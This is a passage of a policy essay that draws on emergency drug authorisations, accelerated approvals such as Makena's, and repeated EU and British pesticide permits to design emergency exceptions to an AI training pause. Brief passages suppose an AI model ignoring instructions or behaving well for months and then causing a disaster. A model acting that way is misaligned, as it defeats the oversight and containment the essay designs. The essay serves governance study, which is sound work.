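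Damage from the authorisation itself is harder to show. A review of sixteen trials, *Convalescent Plasma Treatment in Patients with Covid-19*, found one that stopped early after the US authorisation. Seven ended early because of poor recruitment or because plasma seemed unlikely to help, but the review does not attribute these to the FDA. Another review, *Association between convalescent plasma treatment and mortality in COVID-19*, covered 33 trials. The 30 with fixed enrolment targets supplied only 2,872 of their 5,552 planned patients. This shortfall is also weak evidence of damage, since 14 of the 33 trials were still under way and many were outside the US.

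*The emergency use authorization for COVID‐19 convalescent plasma reduced mortality* (Paneth, Casadevall and Joyner, 2023) argues that the authorisation encouraged research. It counts 18 randomised trials of plasma between the authorisation and September 2021, and only two before it. But trials take months to organise and finish, so some of the later ones may have begun before the authorisation in August 2020. Casadevall and Joyner had also been investigators in the access programme.

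Easy access most likely delayed an answer about plasma, and most of the delay probably came from the earlier programme. One British trial, RECOVERY, supplied 11,558 of the 16,477 patients in the larger review. The American programme had treated nine times as many people as RECOVERY, yet in 2022 it was still uncertain, according to treatment guidelines, which patients plasma might help.

Hydroxychloroquine had the opposite problem of too many trials. Almost 700 COVID-19 trials began in the first quarter of 2020, and one in five tested hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, according to *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*. Early access does less harm when a large trial is already running. Use of the drug outside studies soared after the March authorisation, but RECOVERY still enrolled enough patients to determine by June whether it worked.

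Regulators would face a version of this problem under an AI pause. If a government installed an emergency model across its whole power grid at once, nobody could tell whether the model had stopped the attack or the attackers had given up. Approval could require the government to keep some comparable networks on an older model for a few days. The government might understandably refuse to leave any part of the grid less protected, as patients refuse a placebo, but without some comparison it would have little evidence for keeping the new model.

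### Authorisations that outlasted the emergency

The public health emergency for COVID-19 was legally separate from the declarations that supported the authorisations. It would have expired after 90 days, but the health secretary alone could renew it, and successive secretaries did so every three months, keeping it in force from January 2020 until 11 May 2023.

The authorisations stayed in force after the public health emergency ended. *Medical Products Post-Public Health Emergency* (McCue and Sadove, 2023) explains that the health secretary had amended the original finding in March 2023 to include a "significant potential" for an emergency. The authorisations therefore no longer depended on showing that the emergency was still happening. No exact count exists for the day it ended, but FDA listed 14 authorisations for COVID-19 treatments in January 2023, and Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA,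 Industry Prepare for End to COVID Health Emergency* put the number for tests at about 400.

| Authorisation or declaration | Began | Ends or ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine | 28 March 2020 | 15 June 2020 | 79 days |
| Novavax vaccine | 13 July 2022 | 27 August 2025 | 3 years 1 month |
| Pfizer vaccine | 11 December 2020 | 27 August 2025 | 4 years 8 months |
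| Declaration for COVID-19 tests | 4 February 2020 | 26 December 2026 | 6 years 10 months |
| Declaration for COVID-19 drugs and biological products | 27 March 2020 | 29 June 2027 | 7 years 3 months |
| Government test for H7N9 bird flu | 22 April 2013 | Still in force | Over 13 years |

In August 2025 the FDA revoked the emergency authorisations for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines. FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025) cites wider immunity and the availability of approved vaccines for people aged 65 and over and for younger people at high risk, and says that safety concerns were not the reason. The approvals did not cover healthy people under 65.

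The remaining COVID-19 declarations will soon end too, because the health secretary determined on 29 June 2026 that circumstances no longer justified them. The three for medical devices, including tests and masks, end on 26 December, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Emergency Use Authorization* (2026). The one for drugs and biological products ends six months later, according to FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*. The health department said that approved treatments were now widely available and that companies needed time to seek ordinary approval, as Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) reports. Adolescents can still get the antiviral drug Paxlovid only under an emergency authorisation.

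Ordinary approval has gradually replaced many of these authorisations, and the law requires the FDA to review each product's progress towards it. But several older authorisations remain in place. In 2024 the health secretary widened the finding that supports the H7N9 test authorisations to cover all influenza A viruses with pandemic potential, and that threat has no obvious end.

A newer declaration, from August 2025, covers animal drugs against the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh. Another, ASPR's *Declaration That Circumstances Exist Justifying an Authorization Pursuant to Section 564* (2026), is based on the defence secretary's finding of an actual or potential military emergency.

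### How far the comparison with AI training goes

Much of the procedure would suit an AI pause, including the public declaration, if someone independent of the applicant made it. But the treaty should leave out "significant potential". There is always a significant potential for a cyberattack, so a declaration on that basis might never end.

The requirement that there be no alternative would also work well for AI training. Officials could follow the FDA in judging separately whether an existing model is adequate and whether it is available. An adequate model might belong to a rival government that would not share it, or that the applicant would not trust to protect its power grid.

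Developers could be required to report attempts to steal the weights, cases where the model ignored instructions, and any use outside the declared purpose. They could also submit most of their safety evidence in advance, as drug companies do, which would shorten the review without weakening it.

The comparison between medicines and AI training is much weaker for correcting mistakes. If a drug turns out to be seriously harmful, revoking its authorization stops new patients from starting it, so the harm stops growing. Revocation worked less completely for hydroxychloroquine, which doctors could still prescribe because the FDA had approved it for other diseases. But once somebody has stolen a model's weights, the regulator can no longer limit how long the model is used.

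Drugs also tend to harm patients one at a time, so doctors can get some warning from a pattern in the reports. A dangerous model might do nothing alarming for months and then cause a single disaster, so a clean record would be much less reassuring for a model than for a drug.

A patient can refuse an emergency drug and usually bears the risk personally, but people in other countries could not refuse the risk from an AI model that their governments had never approved. A vote by the treaty's members would be a poor substitute for those people's consent, though better than a decision by the applicant's government alone.

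These differences matter most for the "may be effective" standard. The earlier comparison of expected harms assumed that the model would work. If it works only with probability e, approval makes sense only if p × e × H is greater than D. For example, if the emergency is 90 percent likely to be real and the model has a 30 percent chance of helping, the expected harm from the model must be less than 27 percent of the harm it could prevent. A regulator could reasonably accept a low e in a desperate situation, as the FDA did in March 2020, but only with good evidence that D was less than p × e × H.

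An emergency procedure for AI should therefore accept weaker evidence that a model will help, but not weaker evidence that its developer can contain it. Section 564 makes no such distinction, since it weighs known and potential risks against known and potential benefits. That flexibility was reasonable for a malaria drug that doctors had long used, but a new model above the treaty's limit would have no history of use.

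The medicine procedure suits the use of a trained model better than the training itself. If the weights stay in a secure building and users reach the model only through a controlled connection, a regulator can withdraw access much as the FDA withdraws a drug. A treaty could require one approval for the training run, with strict proof of containment, and a second for using the model. The second could follow section 564 fairly closely, accepting weaker evidence of benefit, requiring incident reports and letting the regulator revoke approval at any time.

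## Provisional drug approvals and the trials that came late

Emergency use authorisation requires a declared emergency, but the FDA can also approve a drug provisionally without one, by accepting incomplete evidence and requiring the company to supply the rest later. It has done this since 1992 under a procedure called accelerated approval, so there is a long record of how often companies complied.

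### Approval on an indirect measure

Accelerated approval is for drugs that treat serious diseases and improve on existing treatments. The FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) explains that the evidence must be as strong as for an ordinary approval, but it can show an effect on a stand-in for the benefit patients want. For a cancer drug, the stand-in is often tumour shrinkage rather than longer life or feeling better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check the real benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

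A recent example is the lung cancer drug Zepzelca. On 30 September 2026, the FDA withdrew the drug's accelerated approval for patients whose cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy. It did so because a trial had failed to show that the drug helped people live longer, according to *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026). The company can still sell Zepzelca for another use.

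The European Union's version, conditional marketing authorisation, must be renewed every year. An American accelerated approval continues until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it. The European rule makes the company apply to keep its approval, but this achieves little if regulators renew out of habit. Prescrire's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, which uses the term for provisional approvals in general, argues that they are easier to grant than to revoke, and gives the example of Makena, an American drug to prevent premature birth.

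### How often the evidence arrived

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approvals for more than five years. According to HealthDay's *AACR*, 63 percent had become regular approvals, 22 percent had been withdrawn, and 15 percent were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. Those percentages correspond to 29, 10 and 7 approvals. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 43 percent, or about 20, so the FDA must have converted at least nine to regular approval without a confirmatory trial that showed a benefit.

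A larger study, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025), examined 90 approvals granted between 2012 and 2020 and found a similar pattern. By November 2024, the FDA had converted 51 to regular approval, 16 had been withdrawn, and 23 were still awaiting confirmation. Even the newest had been in force for almost four years, although Naci and colleagues put the median length of a confirmatory trial at 17 months.

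The FDA converted 26 of those 51 approvals based on another indirect measure, without proof of longer survival. This may be reasonable for a slow cancer, where a survival trial can take many years. But it means the number of confirmed approvals overstates how often patients learned whether a drug would extend their lives.

Trials have also run late for drugs that do not treat cancer. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), counted 278 accelerated approvals of all kinds from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs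 with overdue trials.

About two-thirds of the incomplete trials were still within the timetables that the FDA and the companies had agreed on, so an approval could go unconfirmed for years without anyone missing a deadline. Only 13 percent of the approvals had been withdrawn, half of them since January 2021. The growing number of approvals explains some of the recent rise in withdrawals, but regulators had probably also been slow to act on earlier failures.

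A later audit, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, reviewed the original decisions on 24 drugs and found problems with three, all of which the FDA had approved despite concerns from its own reviewers or outside advisers. The sample is small, but it suggests that problems with follow-up were more common than problems with the original decisions.

### Makena: twelve years from approval to withdrawal

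Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women, in which 37 percent of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those on a placebo. The placebo figure worried the FDA and its advisers because the researchers had planned the trial expecting only 37 percent of untreated women to deliver early, the same rate as in the women who took Makena.

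The date of birth was also only a stand-in for the health of the baby. In 2006 the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 5 that birth before 37 weeks was not an adequate measure. The agency later accepted it, after new research showed that babies born only a few weeks early also faced higher risks.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken | What slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the confirmatory trial | February 2011 to October 2018 | 7 years 8 months | American women could get the drug without risking a placebo |
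| Announcing the result | October 2018 to March 2019 | 5 months | Analysis of the data |
| Proposing withdrawal | March 2019 to October 2020 | 1 year 7 months | A divided advisory committee |
| Granting a hearing | October 2020 to August 2021 | 10 months | The company contested the proposal and got extra time to submit evidence |
| Holding the hearing | August 2021 to October 2022 | 1 year 2 months | Disputes over documents and procedure |
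| Final decision | October 2022 to April 2023 | 6 months | A written report and another round of arguments |

The confirmatory trial had begun in November 2009, more than a year before the approval. The FDA expected recruiting Americans to become harder once doctors could prescribe Makena, so the trial started in the United States and Canada and then moved abroad. In the end, 61 percent of its 1,708 participants came from Russia and Ukraine. The company later argued that the trial had therefore tested the wrong women.

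*Makena Withdrawal?* (Brennan, 2019) reports that AMAG Pharmaceuticals bought Makena in 2014 for $675 million and took in more than $1 billion from it before the trial ended. Sales in 2017 exceeded $1 million a day. The trial did have trouble recruiting, and there is no evidence that AMAG slowed it deliberately. But AMAG had little financial reason to hurry, and the official deadlines moved back by two years.

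In the trial, Makena did not reduce early births, and serious complications or death affected 5.4 percent of the babies in the Makena group and 5.2 percent in the placebo group. In October 2019 the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. AMAG pointed out that five of the six practising obstetricians on the panel had voted to keep the drug. The FDA took another year to propose withdrawal.

Before Makena, the FDA had never formally forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market, Fortune (2023) reports. Companies had always agreed to withdraw their drugs first. According to AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*, the formal procedure was so onerous that the agency usually pressed companies privately to withdraw. AMAG and its new owner, Covis, insisted on a hearing. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten,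 2023) describes a year of preparation that included choosing advisers, setting the questions they would answer, and handling disputes over documents.

Covis argued that Makena should stay on the market while the company ran a new trial, and that women would be more willing to join a trial of an approved drug. The FDA replied that few women would risk getting a placebo if they could get the drug by prescription, as the first trial had shown. It also expected a new trial to take about ten years. The advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping Makena on the market in the meantime.

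Covis then agreed to withdraw the drug but asked for 21 weeks to wind down sales, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. The FDA instead ended the approval immediately (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*).

Many doctors had stopped prescribing the treatment before the FDA acted, and by the company's own figures its use fell by 45 percent after the trial was published. But one woman who took Makena nine years after it came on the market told BioPharma Dive that none of her doctors had told her the approval was conditional.

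### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, while the final decision on Makena was pending, Congress changed the law. The FDA now "may require, as appropriate" that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025). Companies must report on their trials every six months, as Pink Sheet's *FDA Panel to Consider Strategies for Timely Completion* notes. The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval, which the FDA can use if a company neglects its trial or if the trial fails.

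The timing of confirmatory trials shows some early signs of improvement. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes* reports that most of the 11 novel drugs to receive accelerated approval in 2023 had a confirmatory trial at least under way. It also quotes Richard Pazdur, head of the FDA's cancer centre, saying that the agency had begun turning down applications if confirmatory studies were not far enough along.

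The FDA first used the faster withdrawal procedure against Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. An internal FDA council agreed that the new procedure was an improvement on the old one, though Pazdur still called the withdrawal "arduous". *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, September 2026) found many FDA-ordered studies behind schedule or overdue. That investigation also covered medical devices and safety studies, so it is weak evidence of whether the reform has worked for accelerated approval.

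There is some evidence that starting confirmatory trials early helps. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials of cancer drugs finished sooner if they had begun before approval. Trials of drugs with larger benefits also finished sooner, so some of the difference may come from companies hurrying to confirm their best products.

Requiring a trial to be under way before approval would not have changed Makena's case, because its trial had already started. Requiring most of the American participants to be enrolled by then would have helped more. Pink Sheet's *AMAG's Makena* reports that some of the FDA's advisers concluded after the first vote on the drug that it had come to market too soon. *Accelerated approval* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the agency proposed guidance in January 2025 on when a trial counts as under way.

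### What patients gained from earlier access

The best argument for accelerated approval is that patients with fatal diseases cannot wait for a perfect trial. Naci and colleagues estimate that about 179,000 people on Medicare got cancer drugs early through accelerated approval, and that they gained about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, an average of five months each. About 80 percent of these patients received drugs for uses that the FDA later converted to regular approval.

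*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also found that patients did better on most of the drugs it covered than on existing treatments. Most of the researchers worked for Genentech, a drug company, and comparisons outside randomised trials can mislead if healthier patients get the newer drug. But the researchers are right that a large randomised trial may not be practical for rare cancers.

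The gains behind this average were very uneven. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68 percent of the years gained, while 41 produced no gain and four appear to have shortened lives. Regulators could not have identified the three best drugs with certainty beforehand, so getting them to patients early meant also approving some drugs that failed.

The drugs that failed did not have to stay in use for years, however. Early access cost Medicare about $263,000 for each year of life gained. When Naci and colleagues limited early access to 17 months in their model, the cost fell to about $179,000. That is still above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. But the drop suggests that a shorter provisional period would have cut more waste than benefit.

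### Making delay costly for an AI developer

If a provisional approval has no end date, a company that expects its product to fail profits from each month it delays the review, and the regulator has to contest the approval to end it. The breast cancer drugs in the study by Naci and colleagues fit this pattern. Approvals without a survival benefit took an average of 36.4 months to resolve, compared with 16.3 months for those with one. There were only six of these approvals, though, and a trial of a very effective drug can finish early for reasons unrelated to the company's incentives.

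A developer with provisional permission to train an AI model would have the same incentive. It could finish the model in days and then benefit from using it for as long as the review lasted. If the model was defending a power grid, the government could argue, as Covis did about Makena, that nothing else was available. Treaty officials would probably keep delaying the model's withdrawal, because it would take a working defence away from a member state.

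Automatic expiry would reverse this, because the holder would lose v for each month of delay after expiry. A 2022 bill by Representative Frank Pallone would have let accelerated approvals expire, though with a large loophole, according to Citeline's *US FDA Accelerated Approvals Could Expire Under New Legislation*. Congress instead passed a reform that relied on faster withdrawal.

Since a short training run could finish before its permission expired, officials could approve the computing in instalments. If the earlier example of a defensive run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 chips were split into thirds, each would take about three days. Reviewers could test a saved copy of the model after each third, and training would stop unless they approved the next one. After the last third, the developer would have to stop using the model on a fixed date unless the model had passed the full review.

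Expiry would also let a reviewer end a useful project by doing nothing, as either government could under MIRI's draft. A treaty could treat late evidence and late reviews differently. A developer whose evidence is late should have to delete the model. If the evidence arrived on time but the reviewers are late, inspectors could lock the weights away until there is a decision. The treaty should also forbid renewal on the same evidence, or a developer could extend its permission year after year, as some pesticide users have done.

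Much of the review could be ready before training starts. Inspectors could already have access to the building, and evaluators could have tried their tests on an older model. They could also measure how well the power grid resists attacks before the new model is installed, as a baseline. Many tests of an AI model take hours or days, whereas a pregnancy takes months, so a developer would have less excuse than AMAG for a late result.

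The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. At the Makena hearing, one adviser abstained on whether the drug worked because the trials had not shown that it was ineffective either. Witten agreed that they had not, but recommended withdrawal because nobody had shown that it was effective. Makena might still be on sale if the FDA had needed to prove it ineffective. The evidence on an AI model may often be unclear, because a clean record is less reassuring for a model than for a drug. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe, an unclear result ends the permission.

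This would be fair only if the developer knew in advance what it had to prove. Fixed criteria would also guard against lenient reviewers. Reviewers who have let a developer build a model may be tempted to grant full approval on whatever evidence is available, much as the FDA converted 26 provisional cancer approvals to full approval without proof of longer survival. Before any training begins, the provisional permission should therefore specify the tests, the pass marks and who will run the tests.

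## Emergency pesticide permits that were renewed year after year

An expiry date limits an emergency permit only if the holder cannot easily get another. Under the EU's pesticide rules, emergency permits last no more than 120 days, but governments have reissued some of them every year, including for insecticides that the EU had banned to protect bees. This is a clear example of a standing loophole, an emergency route that people use so routinely that it replaces the ordinary procedure.

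### What Article 53 allows

In the EU, a pesticide's active substance normally needs EU approval, and each product containing it needs authorisation from the national government. Article 53 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009) lets a government allow a product without these approvals "in special circumstances", to deal with a danger that "cannot be contained by any other reasonable means".

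The permit can cover only limited and controlled use. The government must immediately notify the other member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, but it doesn't need their agreement beforehand. The emergency rule for methyl bromide is similar but has a 20-tonne cap, whereas Article 53 sets no maximum quantity.

The Commission can ask the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for an opinion, which is due within a month. It can also propose a decision that stops a government from extending or repeating a permit, and the member states vote on it. Without such a decision, the government can issue the same permit again the next year. Epstein et al. point out that the regulation does not define an emergency.

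The 120-day limit does little to restrict pesticide use on a crop that farmers sow once a year, because one permit can cover all the treated seed they need for the spring. The government can issue a new permit before the next spring.

### How the permits multiplied

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2020) reports that the number of emergency permits rose by 300 percent after the regulation began to apply in 2011. Taken literally, the number quadrupled in less than a decade. The Commission said that governments granted some permits "year after year", but it did not say what share of permits these were, and it had no data on the area of land treated.

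More than 90 percent of the permits were for products whose active substance the EU had already approved. According to the Commission, governments were using Article 53 to get around delays in authorising these products and to help growers of minor crops, which are often too small a market for manufacturers to seek ordinary authorisation. MUCF, the EU's coordination office for minor uses, keeps a list of pest problems that need a treatment. Emergency permits covered 70 percent of the top 100 priorities on that list between 2017 and 2019.

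A pest problem that lasts for years is hardly an emergency, but a farmer with no legal product to treat it may have few options besides an emergency permit. Similarly, the virologists who wanted to study MERS in mice used an emergency exemption because the ordinary rules did not fit their work.

The remaining permits, fewer than one in ten, are more troubling because they covered substances that the EU had not approved and in some cases had banned. A government could therefore use an emergency permit to get around a decision the EU had already made. The legal scholar Mattioli calls Article 53 a "routine unlawful procedure". This seems too sweeping for the permits that only made up for slow paperwork, but it fairly describes what happened with sugar beet.

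### Banned insecticides on sugar beet

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that a plant absorbs and carries through its tissues. Coating sugar beet seed with them protects the young plants from aphids, which spread three viruses known together as virus yellows. Infected beets can be much smaller and contain less sugar. But neonicotinoids harm bees, and in May 2018 the EU banned all outdoor use of three of them: clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam. The ban covered treated seed, except for crops that spend their whole lives in permanent greenhouses.

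Belgium issued emergency permits for treated sugar beet seed that October, less than five months later. In December it added carrots, lettuce and several kinds of chicory. By 2020, ten countries had issued 21 permits for neonicotinoids on sugar beet, according to EFSA's *Pesticides*. The countries were Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, Finland, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Spain. France and Germany also issued permits for the 2020 or 2021 crop.

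Growers argued that nothing else worked as well, and there is good evidence for this. The *Statement of reasons for the decision on the application for emergency authorisation* (2025) from Defra, the British environment ministry, explains that insecticide sprays land on the leaves and largely miss the emerging seedlings. The sprays allowed in England protect the crop for up to six weeks, but the crop is most vulnerable for its first 12 to 16 weeks. In 2020, when English growers had no treated seed, the viruses infected 38 percent of the crop, and about a quarter of the crop was lost. The industry put the cost at about £67 million.

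This is a strong case for using the treatment but a weaker one for calling the situation an emergency. Seed companies apply the coating before sowing, when nobody has yet seen an aphid in the field. Growers were protecting their crops against a danger that returns every year but is only occasionally severe.

### A review that found every permit justified

The Commission tried to stop some of the repeated permits. EFSA had found in 2018 that certain neonicotinoid permits were unjustified, and in May 2019 the Commission proposed to bar two governments from issuing them again. The member states twice failed to reach an opinion, so the Commission adopted the decisions itself in February 2020. The process took about nine months, more than twice as long as a permit can last, so the Commission could block the next year's permit but had little chance of stopping one already in use.

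EFSA's *Neonicotinoids* reports that the agency's second review, which was more favorable to governments than the first, assessed 17 permits from eleven countries for the 2020 and 2021 crops. It found all of them justified, either because there was no alternative or because pests might become resistant to the alternatives. The resistance argument can justify a permit even while another insecticide still works, and it will usually apply equally well the following year.

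Lythgo and Gardi (2021) presented the review for EFSA in *Emergency authorisations of neonicotinoid pesticides 2020-21* and acknowledged its limits. EFSA had accepted the governments' information about alternatives without checking it. Nobody had defined an emergency, so EFSA had borrowed a test from another article of the regulation, which covers approving hazardous substances for up to five years. It asked why Belgium, Denmark and Slovakia had not relied on crop rotation, an effective defence against some of the pests. Croatia's permit covered aphids, but there was no assessment for them. Lythgo and Gardi also suggested looking more closely at neighbouring regions that managed without neonicotinoids.

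PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, called EFSA's work "non-scientific". This is harsh, since EFSA published both its method and its doubts. But the method could only show that neonicotinoids were useful against a pest, not that there was an emergency.

### The court ruling of January 2023

PAN Europe, another association and a beekeeper had challenged the Belgian permits, and a Belgian court referred the case to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. The Court based its judgment in *Pesticide Action Network Europe ASBL and Others v État belge* (2023), case C-162/21, on the wording of Article 53. The article makes an exception to the rule that every pesticide needs authorisation, but it does not mention the EU's separate power to ban treated seed that poses a serious risk. A government can therefore issue an emergency permit for a substance that the EU has not approved,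 but not for treated seed that the EU has expressly banned.

The Belgian court had also asked whether "special circumstances" could include a danger that is only plausible, or one that is "foreseeable, common and even cyclical". The judges did not answer because they had already settled the case on the other ground. That question mattered most for repeated permits, and it is still open for every product that the EU has not expressly banned.

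Because of the ruling, France's highest administrative court revoked the sugar beet permits for 2021 and 2022 as illegal, according to the Conseil d'État's *Neonicotinoids*, though growers had sown both crops long before. Elsewhere, the ruling caused confusion. The European Commission's *Informal Technical Meeting on emergency authorisations* (2023) records that governments asked whether the ruling covered uses other than seed treatment, and that the Commission had not reached a final position. Several governments warned of severe consequences for sugar beet, maize and sunflowers.

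In an August letter, the campaign group PAN Europe (2023) counted 29 emergency permits for EU-banned pesticides in 14 countries since the start of the year. Some of these permits may not have broken the ruling, which was about treated seed, since the letter also covers diquat, a weedkiller. But the count suggests that governments still regarded Article 53 as a way to use banned products.

### A British permit that depended on a forecast

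Britain kept Article 53 when it left the EU. For each crop from 2021 to 2025, sugar beet growers in England applied to use Cruiser SB, a seed coating that contains thiamethoxam. The government approved the first four applications, but growers could use the coating only if a forecast of virus infection passed a set threshold. Rothamsted Research, an agricultural institute, issued the forecast on 1 March, shortly before sowing.

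| Year | Threshold | Forecast infection | Cruiser SB used? | Actual infection in untreated crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9% | 8.37% | No | 2% |
| 2022 | 19% | 68.9% | Yes, on 71% of the surveyed crop | 6.9% |
| 2023 | 63% | 67.5% | Yes, on 60% | 1.1% |
| 2024 | 65% | 83% | Yes, on 58% | 4.1% |

In the first year the trigger worked as intended. BBRO (2021), the industry's research organisation, says the applicants and the government agreed on the terms in October 2020, five months before the forecast was known. BBRO's *Virus Yellows Forecast 2021 and Vydate 10G update* (2021) reports that the forecast fell less than one percentage point short of the threshold, so growers went without the treatment. Some newspapers thought the government had changed its mind, but Defra's *Reporting of the threshold for use of emergency pesticide authorisation* (2021) explains that the government had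 only applied its own condition.

Defra's *Emergency pesticide authorisation to protect sugar beet crop conditionally approved* records that the threshold then rose steeply. This was probably because the model forecasts how much of the crop would be infected if growers did nothing, and sprays usually keep infection far lower. In 2019, for example, the forecast was 39 percent and actual infection was 1.8 percent. The 19 percent threshold set for 2022 would have allowed the treatment in a year like 2019, even though hardly any growers needed it.

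Even the higher thresholds did not separate the bad years from the mild ones. The forecast was 82 percent in 2020, when 38 percent of the crop was infected, and 83 percent in 2024, when infection in untreated crops was about 4 percent. Any threshold high enough to prevent use in 2024 would also have prevented it in 2020, the one year when growers badly needed it. Some sprays were hard to get in 2020, which may have made infection worse, and in 2024 the treated fields may have protected their neighbours. With only six years of data, Defra's economists had little confidence in any threshold.

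The trigger was also set at the wrong level for an emergency. It marked the point at which the treatment would pay for itself. According to Defra's economists, Cruiser SB added about £8 per hectare to the cost of a crop worth about £2,300, and an infected plant lost a quarter of its yield. Treated crops still had an infection rate of about 1.3 percent. If 2.6 percent of an untreated crop were infected, the treatment would therefore save:

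(0.026 − 0.013) × 0.25 × £2,300 ≈ £7.50 per hectare

This is roughly what it cost, so the break-even point was less than a tenth of the 2020 infection rate. The calculation left out any harm to bees.

The forecast was independent of the government but less independent of the growers. Rothamsted produced it under contract to BBRO, according to Farmers Weekly's *Neonics get green light for use on sugar beet seed this spring*. There is no sign that the contract affected the numbers, and the 2021 forecast went against the industry's interests.

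### Why the fifth application failed

In January 2025 the minister responsible for pesticides, Emma Hardy, refused the application for that year's crop. She accepted that there was a danger, that the circumstances were special, that no other reasonable means could contain the danger, and that use would be limited and controlled. She refused it because she did not think the treatment was necessary, a test that required weighing its benefits against its possible harm.

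Hardy set the danger level at the infection rate where growers would start to have negative cash flow, which was much higher than the break-even point. The economists did not expect more growers to have negative cash flow unless the forecast passed about 80 percent. Even in a reasonable worst case, the vast majority of growers would not suffer significant financial harm, and growers could buy insurance.

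There was also new evidence of harm. Published studies had found that half of the thiamethoxam in Cruiser SB breaks down in at most 172 days. Government soil measurements from fields where growers used Cruiser SB in 2022 put the figure at 362 days, according to *Defra’s Chief Scientific Adviser’s advice on use of Cruiser SB* (Henderson, 2024). At that rate, about 80 percent of the thiamethoxam would still be in the soil after 120 days, the maximum length of a permit.

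Henderson also pointed out that growers were losing interest in Cruiser SB. The share who chose not to use it rose from 30 percent in 2022 to 42 percent in 2024. The Health and Safety Executive, which assesses pesticides, had not recommended approval in any of the five years because of the risk to bees, but ministers had approved the first four applications. Britain's change of government since the last approval may have mattered as much to the fifth decision as the soil data.

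The growers' union objected that the refusal left its members exposed. It noted that the application had again asked to use the treatment only if the forecast was high (NFU 2025). The complaint was reasonable, since Hardy refused before the forecast existed. But earlier forecasts had predicted infection so badly that waiting for another would not have helped much.

The trigger did not address the harm from the treatment. The Office for Environmental Protection's *Assessment process for emergency authorisations of pesticides to be updated* reports that the government broke environmental law by granting the 2023 and 2024 permits without properly considering what Cruiser SB might do to protected wildlife sites. The ministry agreed to introduce a new assessment process by November 2026.

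### Why renewal became routine

Under Article 53, governments judged each permit on its own. They had to show that growers had no good alternative that year, but they did not have to explain why there was still none after several years. The permits may have delayed the alternatives. A beet variety with partial resistance to the viruses is already on sale, but its yields are so low that it makes economic sense only if infection in the field reaches 62 percent. Growers who can count on treated seed have little reason to plant it or to pay to develop a better one.

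The governments that issued the permits answered to the growers who wanted them, while the harm fell on bees. If neighbouring countries were issuing permits, a government that refused put its own growers at a disadvantage. The requirement to notify other countries may have added to the pressure to issue permits, because every government then knew what farmers in competing countries were allowed to use.

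In the EU, the effective restraints on national governments came from outside, first from the Commission's decisions against two countries and then from the court ruling. Britain had no such outside body, but each application required a new decision with published reasons. When the soil measurements changed the evidence, the minister only had to refuse a new permit, which is easier than withdrawing an existing one, as the FDA found with Makena.

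An AI treaty could prevent routine renewal by allowing only one emergency permission for each danger. If the danger continued, the next request would go through the ordinary procedure, as Poland's torpedo maintenance did under the ozone treaty. The limit should apply to the danger rather than the project, because a developer could get around a limit on projects by renaming the next one. The treaty should also deny emergency permission to anyone whose request the ordinary body has recently refused, unless the facts have changed. Under such a rule, Belgium could not have permitted treated seed five months after the EU banned it.

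### What could trigger an emergency training run

An AI treaty could also copy the British trigger. Governments would approve the terms of a defensive training run in advance, but the run could start only once an outside measurement passed a set threshold. The trigger might be a million households without electricity for 48 hours for the failing power grid, or a certain number of hospital admissions per week for an epidemic. These figures are illustrations, but the sugar beet permits offer some guidance on choosing real ones.

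The measurement should cover only the damage that existing defences fail to prevent. Rothamsted's forecast ignored sprays, so it made most years look like disasters. Counting attempted cyberattacks instead of households without power would repeat this mistake, because engineers and existing AI models would stop many of the attacks.

The trigger should also require a real emergency. A model that finds flaws in a grid's software would be useful in almost any week, so a trigger based on whether the model was worth training would nearly always be met.

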